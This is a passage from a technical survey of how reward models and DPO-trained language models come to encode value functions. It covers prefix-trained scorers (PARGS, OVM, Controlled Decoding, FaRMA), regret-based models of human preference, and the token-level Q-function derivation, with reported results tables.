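Better final scores and better PPO results therefore don't establish that a reward model has learned values. The two papers use different tasks, and neither runs the other's method, so they don't show which loss is better. Yang and colleagues also report no scores for unfinished answers. So Nath and colleagues' evidence for values is their results with partial solutions and the filter, and it would be useful to compare those results with ones from a model trained with a text loss.

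### Contrastive values in a robot policy

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a larger experiment with contrastive values in PRTS, their robot system, which learns from successful demonstrations instead of preferences. The network computes its vector for the robot's situation and action without access to the instruction, so a high similarity between that vector and the instruction's vector must come from what the network has learned about which actions serve which goals.

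PRTS also includes a comparison that isolates the contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a second 4-billion-parameter model with the same architecture, data and procedure but set the weight of the contrastive loss to zero. They then trained both models to carry out the simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark and tested them, without further training, on altered versions of those tasks:

| Test | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
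|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 76.5% | 81.4% |
| LIBERO-Pro, average | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| LIBERO-Pro, new positions | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| LIBERO-Pro, new instructions | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| LIBERO-Pro, altered objects | 84.5% | 82.3% |

LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting position. The benefit is small on familiar tasks and largest when the robot has to adapt. This is similar to the reward-model experiments, which showed gains on unfamiliar data. The contrastive loss has one part that matches actions to instructions and another that represents progress over time. The comparison removes both parts at once, so the benefit might come mainly from learning which task the robot is doing rather than from representing progress.

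Zhang and colleagues also examined the learned values directly, using a recording of a robot putting two shoes in a box. The model had not trained on this set of tasks. With the correct instruction, its score rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 as the box closed. When the instruction was instead to put a soy-sauce bottle and a paper cup in the box, the score for the same actions stayed between 0.04 and 0.20.

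The scores therefore distinguish the two goals and broadly follow progress. The theory predicts an equal rise at every step, but the measured curve had local peaks and its largest jump near the end. The test also used only one recording, of a successful attempt, so it doesn't show whether the score would fall when the robot was about to fail.

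## Reward models trained on prefixes

Nath and colleagues' contrastive loss shapes a reward model's scores for unfinished answers indirectly, through the hidden states. Developers can also train these scores directly by including prefixes in the training data. A prefix has no reward of its own, so they have to choose a target for it, and different targets produce different value functions.

### Prefixes that inherit the preference label

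Rashid and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for the arbitrary prefix scores described in their Theorem 1. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length $i$ and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to what is left:

$$L_i = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{1:i}) - r(x,y_l^{1:i})\big)$$

Here $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of an answer. The prefix of the preferred answer is labeled as preferred, although nobody has compared the two prefixes. Many of these labels will be misleading, because a good opening can belong to an answer that people rejected.

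With enough data, however, the labels add up to a forecast. Lemma 2 of the paper says that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores of two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(x,s_1) - r(x,s_2)\big) = P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x, s_1, s_2)$$

The right-hand side is the share of pairs in which the answer that begins with $s_1$ beats the one that begins with $s_2$. The proof uses the standard fact that this kind of loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency.

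If prefix A leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and prefix B does so 20% of the time, a judge who always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, and chooses at random when both are correct or both are incorrect, will pick the answer that begins with A 75% of the time. A's score should therefore be ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. These scores forecast success under a particular policy, the mixture of writers whose answers are in the dataset.

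The lemma assumes that one score per prefix can reproduce every win rate, which isn't always possible. Consider prefixes that lead to correct answers 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Under the same judge, the 90% prefix beats the 50% prefix in 70% of pairs, and the 50% prefix beats the 10% prefix just as often. Each win rate requires a score gap of 0.85. The total gap of 1.69 gives the 90% prefix an 84% chance of beating the 10% prefix, but its true win rate is 90%. The scores can still rank the prefixes correctly.

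The loss also compares only prefixes of equal length, although the lemma covers prefixes of different lengths. Adding a constant to the score of every 50-token prefix would therefore not change the loss. Such a shift is harmless in ARGS, but it could distort PPO's advantage estimates if the scores were used as a critic.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method, which they call PARGS, by using the scores to steer language models token by token. In the summarization experiment, they gave an existing reward model one more epoch of training on prefixes and used it to steer a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. A separate reward model, trained on full answers, then scored the output for 100 prompts. They ran similar tests on dialogue (HH-RLHF) and general instructions (UltraFeedback):

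| Method | Summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |
| Best of 10 finished answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The fairest comparison is between ARGS and greedy PARGS, because both pick the highest-scoring token. Training on prefixes improved summaries but made no difference on the HH-RLHF dialogues, where even the sampled version of PARGS did not significantly outperform any method except ordinary sampling. GPT-4 preferred PARGS summaries to those from ARGS in 73% of comparisons, to those from DPO in 59% and to those from PPO in 56%. In dialogue, it preferred PARGS to DPO in only 27% of comparisons, with 14% tied.

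The extra epoch of training might account for some of the improvement on summaries. The average reward rose with the amount of prefix data, from 1.64 with as many prefix examples as full ones to 2.36 with twice as many. These experiments measure the quality of the steered text, so they do not test whether the prefix scores match the win rates in the lemma.

People labeled the summarization and HH-RLHF data, and a language model labeled UltraFeedback. Giving prefixes the labels of their finished answers clearly helped on one of the two human-labeled datasets and hardly helped on the other.

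### Copying the outcome to every step

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, use correctness labels instead of preferences. They sample solutions from a language model, check each final answer, and copy the result to every step of the solution. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss for a solution is

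$$L = \sum_t \big(f(s_t) - y\big)^2$$

where $f(s_t)$ is the network's output after step $t$. A flawless first step gets a label of 0 if the solution later goes wrong. This looks like a mistake in the labels, but squared error turns such labels into a forecast. For any prediction $v$ at a prefix $s$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(v-y)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(v - E[y \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(y \mid s)$$

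The variance does not depend on the prediction $v$, so training can reduce only the squared distance between $v$ and the average outcome. The best prediction is therefore the average outcome, which is the probability of a correct answer when the labels are 0 and 1. The same argument works for any numerical reward.

The average is over the solutions in the training set, so $f$ learns the value under the language model that wrote them. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems. Most long prefixes probably occur only once in such a dataset. A network that memorized the training data would reproduce the single outcome of each such prefix instead of a probability. To forecast well, the network has to generalize across similar prefixes. Yu and colleagues trained for only one pass through the GSM8K data, which makes memorization less likely.

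At the last step, the answer is visible and the same network evaluates whether it is correct. This let Yu and colleagues compare two ways of using one trained network. In the first, it picks the best of $K$ finished solutions. In the second, it guides the search. The language model proposes $K$ continuations in total at each step, and only the highest-scoring ones are kept.

| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
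|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 38.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote over 100 solutions | 57.4% | 72.6% |
| Pick the best of 20 finished solutions | 65.5% | 81.8% |
| Guide the search with $K = 20$ | 69.0% | 82.6% |
| Pick the best of 100 finished solutions | 71.9% | 84.7% |
| Guide the search with $K = 100$ | 73.8% | 84.7% |

Guidance helps Llama 2 more than Mistral, and the benefit shrinks as $K$ grows. The results for guided search are slightly inflated because Yu and colleagues report the best of several settings for the number of surviving solutions. But guidance also raised the share of correct solutions among Llama 2's final candidates from 33% to about 66% at $K = 20$, so the scores for partial solutions are clearly informative.

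Results on GSM8K cannot show whether these scores measure value or the quality of the work so far. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 label each step as correct, incorrect or unnecessary, then trained two more networks on those labels, one to predict whether a step was logically correct and the other to predict whether it was both correct and helpful. The two sets of labels agreed on 98.6% of steps, so a network trained only on correctness could guide the search almost as well as one trained to forecast.

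The Game of 24 separates the two much better. The player combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, adding the ones is perfectly good arithmetic, but it leaves 2, 4 and 6, which cannot make 24. Multiplying the ones leaves 1, 4 and 6, which can. In this game, the labels for correct steps and for correct, helpful steps agreed only 56.9% of the time. Yu and colleagues used each network to choose one of 20 candidates at every step:

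| Training labels | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Whether each step is legal | 6.0% |
| Whether each step is legal and can lead to a solution | 72.7% |
| Whether the final answer is correct, copied to every step | 76.7% |

Without guidance, 8.8% of the language model's solutions were correct, so knowing which steps were legal did not help. Labels copied from the outcomes worked about as well as labels that identified the useful steps. This is good evidence that the network learned to forecast outcomes, because judging only the arithmetic so far could not produce this result. However, the labels were exact and the puzzles had at most a few steps. Human preferences between long answers are noisier, and much more can happen between a prefix and its outcome.

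### Regression on sampled rewards

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, apply the same regression to a learned reward. They begin with a reward model trained on human preferences and then train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict its scores. One version samples answers from the language model that the scorer will steer, called the base model, and uses the loss

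$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - r(x,y)\big)^2, \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}$$

By the argument above, the best possible scorer gives the average final reward when the base model continues from the prefix. If it were trained on answers that people wrote, it would instead give the prefix's value when those people continue from it.

A second version, CD-Q, can learn from answers by any writer because its target uses the base model's next-token probabilities:

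$$V(s) \leftarrow \sum_v \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid s)\,V(sv)$$

At the EOS token, the target is the reward itself. With the values of A and B from the earlier example, the target for the prompt is 0.45. Repeating this step carries the reward backwards from the end of an answer to its beginning. But the network now learns from its own estimates, so an error at one position can spread to earlier ones.

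Mudgal and colleagues use the scorer to multiply the base model's probability for each candidate token by $e^{\lambda V(sv)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the scorer steers the model. They prove that the resulting policy is the best one for an objective that, at each token, rewards advantage over the base model and penalizes departures from it. That objective is narrower than the usual RLHF objective, whose best policy depends on soft values.

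Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, as both the base model and the scorer. On finished HH-RLHF answers, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 70.9% of test pairs. The two scorers did so in only 62.9% and 63.1%, even though their training target at the end of an answer is the reward model's score. They attribute the gap to noisy training data. Another possible cause is that the scorers were trained on answers to Reddit conversations, which may differ from the answers in HH-RLHF.

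Even so, the HH-RLHF scorers were useful when they compared blocks of several tokens. The base model generates $K$ possible blocks, the highest-scoring one is kept, and the process repeats. A larger PaLM 2 model rated the replies as more helpful and harmless than the base model's, though picking the best of $K$ complete replies worked even better. Steering one token at a time gave little improvement over the other methods.

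Another experiment used reply length as the reward, which avoids the problem of an unreliable reward model. With six candidates per block, CD-Q lengthened replies about as much as picking the longest of 50 complete replies. Blocks normally contain the same number of tokens, so the candidates cannot normally be ranked by their length so far. The scorer could have been predicting which replies would continue longest, but it could also have done fairly well just by avoiding blocks in which the reply ended.

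Mudgal and colleagues then replaced the base model with larger PaLM 2 models and kept the old scorers. This worked about as well as picking the best of $K$ complete replies from the new models. A value learned under one policy can therefore remain useful for a related policy, even if it is no longer exact. Rashid and colleagues had listed having to retrain the scorer for each new base model as a drawback of this approach. In their summarization experiment, Controlled Decoding reached an average reward of 0.32, well below ARGS and PARGS.

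### The best possible continuation

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that a prefix should receive the score of its best possible continuation. Their method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and a second loss on prefixes:

$$L_b = \frac{1}{2}\Big(V(s) - \max_v V(sv)\Big)^2$$

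The second loss pulls the score of a prefix towards the highest score that any next token would give it. If the two scores match at every position, the score of a prefix equals the highest final reward reachable from it. The formula doesn't include a policy, so the probability of a continuation doesn't affect the score.

The paper gives an example in which this target differs from an average. The base model turns a "risky" prefix into an answer worth 6 or −6 with equal chance, and always turns a "safe" prefix into an answer worth 4. For comparison, suppose people choose between finished answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. The answer from the risky prefix then wins 88% of the time if it is worth 6 and almost never if it is worth −6, so its overall win rate is 44%.

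| Training target | Risky prefix | Safe prefix | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited preference label | −0.24 | 0 | Safe |
| Average reward | 0 | 4 | Safe |
| Best possible reward | 6 | 4 | Risky |

(Only the difference between the scores in the first row is meaningful.) Inherited labels and average rewards agree here, but they can disagree because a win rate does not measure how bad the losing answers are. If the risky prefix led to 6 in 60% of cases, it would win 53% of comparisons and get the higher inherited-label score, but its average reward would be just 1.2, far below 4.

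Rashid and colleagues also use a dataset of three comparisons to criticize inherited labels, the method from their earlier paper. The best answer shares a prefix with two poor answers. A mediocre answer, which begins differently, loses to the best answer but beats both poor ones. The best answer's prefix therefore wins only one of the three comparisons, and PARGS learns to score it 0.69 lower than the mediocre answer's prefix.

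By their Theorem 3, FaRMA, given unlimited training and a flexible enough network, scores every prefix of a best answer at least as high as any other prefix. This allows ties, which may be common in text. A language model can write a wrong solution, retract it and start again. If the reward model does not penalize this detour, the best possible reward is almost the same after the error as before it. Scoring prefixes by the best possible reward then does little to discourage mistakes, though a reward model that penalized the detour would preserve some of the difference between prefixes with and without the error.

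The maximum also creates a practical problem because it covers every token in the vocabulary, most of which never follow the given prefix in the training data. If the network overestimates the score of even one of them, the target for the prefix becomes too high. An average weighted by the base model's probabilities would give such a token very little influence.

FaRMA scores all possible next tokens in one pass, just as a language model computes their probabilities, while ARGS and PARGS need a separate pass for each candidate. In the summarization test, FaRMA called the reward model about 53 times per response and ARGS about 597 times. The average generation time was 2.99 seconds for FaRMA and 19.4 seconds for existing methods of this type.

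Rashid and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for HH-RLHF dialogue. Both datasets contain human preferences. A separate reward model again scored the output, for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies:

| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes | Reward, dialogue | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
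| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA matches DPO and PPO on summaries without changing the language model. On dialogue, the better methods differ too little to rank, since the standard errors are close to 0.2. PARGS had a large advantage over ARGS on summaries in the earlier paper, but here it is only 0.10, which is also well within the margin of error.

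The faster generation comes from the architecture, so it isn't evidence for the best-case target. The higher rewards are only weak evidence for it, because none of the other methods uses the same architecture. Comparing FaRMA with a version trained on average rewards would show how much the target contributes.

### Should a value depend on the policy?

Rashid and colleagues object in principle to values like those in Controlled Decoding. They argue that steering is meant to improve on the base model, so it makes no sense to steer with values that depend on that model. A prefix would get a low score just because the base model continues it badly. They think the value should depend only on the preferences that the reward model represents.

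The usual reply is that a value function is defined for a policy, and that reinforcement learning routinely uses a policy's values to improve that policy. If the base model in the example picks the risky and safe prefixes equally often, its average reward is 2. Choosing the prefix with the higher average value raises this to 4, even though the values come from the base model. Choosing the prefix with the higher best-case value and letting the base model finish lowers the average reward from 2 to 0.

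Their objection is stronger when steering continues to the end of the answer. A decoder that can avoid the −6 ending would earn 6 from the risky prefix, but the base model's values steer it to the safe prefix, which earns 4. This error occurs because the values describe how the base model would finish the answer, while the steered model actually finishes it. If the steered model reaches the good ending more than five times in six, the risky prefix has the higher average value. Estimating the values again under the steered policy would reveal this, which is why PPO keeps retraining its critic.

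The best-case score is also a value under a policy, namely one that always finds the highest-scoring continuation, and Rashid and colleagues derive their loss from the equation for an optimal Q-function. Whether that policy is the relevant one depends on how well the actual writer can find such continuations. Soft values lie between the two extremes. With $\beta = 1$, the risky prefix has a soft value of 5.31, which is higher than the safe one's, but with a stronger penalty of $\beta = 10$ it falls to 1.70.

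## Preferences that teach advantage instead of reward

Reward models trained on prefixes learn values because developers add a target for unfinished answers. The preferences themselves could also contain a forecast, if people judge behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people do judge this way. In a follow-up paper, they work out what a reward model learns from such preferences.

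### Two models of how people choose

Suppose a person compares two stretches of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, each with $n$ steps. In the usual model, the person compares partial returns, meaning the reward collected within each stretch:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Knox and colleagues' alternative uses regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

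$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(G(\tau_2) - G(\tau_1)\big), \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The star marks values under the best possible policy. If actions have certain outcomes, the values in the middle cancel, and the regret is

$$G(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\tau) + V^*(s_n)\big]$$

This is the best total available at the start minus the best total still achievable after the stretch, counting the reward already collected.

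In one of their examples, every step costs 1 until an agent reaches a goal. Suppose it starts five steps away:

| Behaviour | Reward collected | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split between the two, because both have a partial return of −2. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the steps towards the goal. The models also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

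### The delivery study

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and an ordinary move costs $1, with extra costs for brick roads and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives, usually three moves long. The researchers discarded data from 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

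The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate each drive's partial return and regret and test how well each predicted the choices. The measure is the average loss on held-out preferences:

| Model of choice | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. A mixture of the two models has separate weights for the reward collected, the value of the end state and the value of the start state. With the weight on reward scaled to 1, the end state's weight was 0.94 and the start state's was −0.53. Under the regret model these two weights would be 1 and −1, and under the partial-return model both would be zero. People therefore counted the value of where a drive ended almost as much as the reward along the way, but subtracted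 only about half the value of where it began.

The size of the gap depends on which pairs people saw. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. The participants also knew the rewards and could see the whole map, so they could judge what would happen next much more easily than someone rating a chatbot.

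### Fitting an advantage and calling it a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return. Both models of choice have the same form:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t g(s_t^1,a_t^1) - \sum_t g(s_t^2,a_t^2)\Big)$$

The superscripts show which stretch a step belongs to. The learner fits $g$ with the usual loss and treats it as a reward. But if people chose by regret, the optimal advantage $A^*$ generated their choices, so the fitted "reward" is an estimate of $A^*$.

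An agent with the exact optimal advantage function can act optimally by picking the action with the highest advantage in each state. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage.

An agent that treats the exact advantage as a reward and plans ahead behaves the same as one that simply picks the action with the highest advantage at each step. No action has an advantage above zero, and every state has at least one action with an advantage of exactly zero. The highest possible total from any state is therefore zero, and the agent reaches it by choosing a zero-advantage action every time. Planning is unnecessary because the advantage already takes the future into account. This may help explain why learning often works even when it wrongly assumes that preferences reflect reward. In simulations on 100 grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm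 learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

### Why the sum can mislead an agent about stopping

A fitted advantage need not have a maximum of zero. When every pair contains two stretches of equal length, adding a constant to the score of every step leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose an agent stands next to the goal in the earlier example and the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high:

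| Action | True advantage | Fitted score | Result of adding up fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step onto the goal | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 once, and then the task ends |
| Bump into a wall | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 each time, without limit |
| Step away | −2 | −0.5 | 1 for each round trip, without limit |

An agent that picks the highest-scoring action steps onto the goal, but one that maximizes the total score never does, because bumping into the wall forever gives a higher total. If the scores were too low instead, each additional step might lower the total, and the agent would stop even in a task where it should keep going.

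Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that any difference between the two agents would depend on loops, meaning sequences of actions that return to the same state. The agent that adds up scores never stops if some loop has a positive total score, and always stops if every loop has a negative one. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

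The researchers generated all these preferences with the regret model, so the runs show what follows if people choose by regret. The evidence that people do choose this way comes from the delivery study.

Comparing stretches with different numbers of real steps helps determine the constant. Knox and colleagues let some stretches end early and fill the remaining steps with zeros. Adding 1.5 to every real step adds 4.5 to a three-step stretch but only 1.5 to one that ended after one step, so the loss changes. In simulations on 30 grids, this moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

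The same problem had appeared in the delivery study. With the first batch of human preferences, policies trained under the partial-return model did worse than random actions. The researchers then collected more comparisons, including some in which one drive ended earlier than the other. With all the data, both models of human preference led to near-optimal policies, but the regret model did so more often with small training sets.

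### When the behaviour is a chatbot's reply

Knox and colleagues apply this argument to language models by treating a whole reply as one action and the conversation so far as the state. The usual interpretation is that the reward model's score is a reply's immediate reward, and fine-tuning maximizes that score one reply at a time. This amounts to setting the discount factor between replies to zero, so later turns don't count, which Knox and colleagues find hard to justify for a chatbot. If raters choose by regret, the score is instead the reply's optimal advantage, which already includes its effect on later turns. Maximizing it one reply at a time is then correct, and the training code stays the same.

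Suppose a user asks for help with a program but leaves out the error message. Guessing immediately earns a reward of 0.4, and the user then leaves. Asking for the message earns no immediate reward but leads to a solution with a reward of 1. Raters who judge immediate reward will prefer the guess 60% of the time. Raters who judge regret will prefer the question 65% of the time, because the guess earns 0.6 less than the best possible total.

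The word "advantage" is more specific than such data can support. Both replies follow the same conversation, so $V^*$ is the same for both and cancels:

$$A^*(s,a_1) - A^*(s,a_2) = Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)$$

The scores could therefore also be Q-values plus the usual arbitrary constant for each prompt. Under the regret model, a reward model trained on replies from the middle of conversations learns a kind of value function, which ranks replies by how well the conversation could go afterwards. It does not learn how promising one conversation is compared with another. Even exact advantages would leave this out, because the best reply has an advantage of zero whether the conversation is hopeless or excellent.

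The shared starting point also makes the delivery study more relevant to chatbots than its overall fit might suggest. The participants departed from the regret model mainly in how they weighted the start state, which doesn't matter when two replies follow the same conversation. But the study used a driving game, so it can't show whether chatbot raters also give the end state nearly full weight, as those participants did.

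If the task ends with the reply, $Q^*$ equals the reply's reward, and both models of choice predict the same preferences. Knox and colleagues note this special case for behaviours that start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and end in a terminal state. A summary or mathematics solution judged as a whole fits that description. For such data, calling the score an advantage instead of a reward doesn't change what it measures.

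Nor do judgments of whole answers reveal the advantage of each token. With no discounting and one reward at the end, the optimal advantages of an answer's tokens add up to

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

As with Rashid and colleagues' prefix scores, people's choices don't determine how to divide a total among tokens. A token-by-token interpretation requires a further assumption, such as the one used to interpret a DPO-trained model as a Q-function.

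Knox and colleagues' argument is about what the fitted function's output means. They make no claim about hidden states, and in their main simulations they stored the function as a table with an entry for each state and action, which has no hidden states.

### What if people are wrong about the future?

The regret model assumes people can recognize the best available behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that this assumption mixes people's goals with their beliefs. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers moving left. If a learning algorithm uses the real layout and assumes the person knows it too, it will infer a large reward on the left.

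They propose that people instead compare the bootstrapped return, the measure that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* later used:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

$V$ is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so the mistaken belief can go into $V$ without distorting $r$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the person's goals under certain conditions, including that the starting state has no lasting effect on how often the person expects each state to occur. The method also works if people choose by partial return, because $V$ can be zero. As further evidence that people look ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite an early experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), in which reward functions fitted under the partial-return model came to reflect anticipated rewards.

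Separating $r$ from $V$ would be difficult for text. Each reply leads to a different state, so a comparison of single replies reveals only differences in the sum $r + V$. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn a rater's false expectations along with the rater's goals, and its scores would not distinguish the two.

Another objection is that a rater may judge an action by what the actual policy would do next, not by what the best policy would do. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, from negative regret, which it defines as $Q^\pi - V^*$ for the policy $\pi$ that produced the behaviour. Suppose the best policy has a 90% chance of success both before and after an action, but the actual policy has only a 70% chance after it. The optimal advantage is zero, while the negative regret is −0.20. A rater who expects the chatbot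 to handle the next turn badly might mark down a reply that a better chatbot could have built on.

Two papers develop these models further. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model of choice that lies between partial return and regret and uses a form of Q-function, which avoids assuming that people can estimate the advantage. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models with negative regret as the preference score and an update similar to DPO's. It argues that people giving feedback naturally look ahead and compare what happened with imagined alternatives. Better training results with this method would not by themselves show that raters think this way.

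### Can the question change the answer?

The most direct new evidence about people comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which tried to change how people choose. Most of its experiments again used the delivery game. Showing people each drive's partial return or regret made their choices follow the quantity they saw more closely, in groups of about 40. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a similar effect, in groups of 10.

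For other participants, only the question changed. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people in each group, the change was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people already tended to choose as the regret model predicts. In an experiment with a new spaceship game, the regret model described untrained people's choices better than the partial-return model described the choices of people trained to follow it. This supports the 2022 finding in a second game, although the groups were small and the participants again knew the rewards.

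If these effects carry over to chatbots, the instructions given to raters will partly determine what a reward model learns. Raters told to judge only whether a reply is accurate would give labels close to immediate reward, while raters asked which reply better serves the user's goal might also consider how later turns would go. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training still treats each answer as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between the models of how people choose. They expect the difference to matter more when language models learn from longer interactions.

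## The Q-function in a DPO-trained model

DPO trains a language model without a reward head or a critic, but *From r to $Q^*$* argues that the resulting model contains a token-level Q-function. The argument relies on RLHF's penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is usually the language model before preference training.

### From the penalty to a value

At each token, the policy pays $\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ for departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues split this penalty in two. The part with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a known number for each token, so they put it into the Q-function:

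$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(sa)$$

The other part rewards the policy for spreading its choices, which turns the usual maximum over next tokens into a "soft" maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

The value after the EOS token is zero. Taking the logarithm of the best policy $\pi^*$ and substituting the first equation gives the central identity:

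$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(sa) - V^*(s)$$

If all the reward comes at the end, the log ratio of any earlier token is simply the change in soft value that the token causes. Adding up the log ratios from the prompt to a prefix $s$ gives $V^*(s) - V^*(x)$, and adding them up over a whole answer gives $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$. Two answers to the same prompt share $V^*(x)$, so it cancels when they are compared. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss produces the DPO loss:

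$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The earlier example with prefixes A and B illustrates the identity if we take its original policy as the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the soft values are 0.57 for the prompt, 0.79 for A and 0.30 for B.

| Choice | Reference model | Best policy | Log ratio |
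|---|---|---|---|
| Start with A | 50% | 62% | +0.22 |
| Start with B | 50% | 38% | −0.28 |
| End well after A | 70% | 86% | +0.21 |
| End badly after A | 30% | 14% | −0.79 |

Choosing A raises the soft value by 0.79 − 0.57 = 0.22, which equals A's log ratio. For an answer that starts with A and ends well, the log ratios sum to 0.22 + 0.21 = 0.43, which equals the answer's reward of 1 minus the prompt's value of 0.57.

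### What the hidden state contains

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. As Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it, the logits are a matrix times the top-layer hidden state. If $u_a$ is the matrix's row for token $a$ and $h(s)$ is the hidden state at the end of prefix $s$, then

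$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta\, u_a \cdot h(s) + c(s)$$

The difference in Q between two next tokens is therefore a linear function of the hidden state. The weights of that function are already in the network, so nobody has to train a probe to find them.

The logits don't include the constant $c(s)$, however. It is the same for every next token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, and a hopeless prefix could have exactly the same logits as an excellent one. The logits rank the possible next tokens but don't measure how well the answer is going. Recovering the value of a prefix relative to its prompt requires running both the policy and the reference model and adding up the log ratios of all the tokens so far. The hidden state at the end of the prefix may or may not contain this total.

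### Why the identity alone is not a discovery

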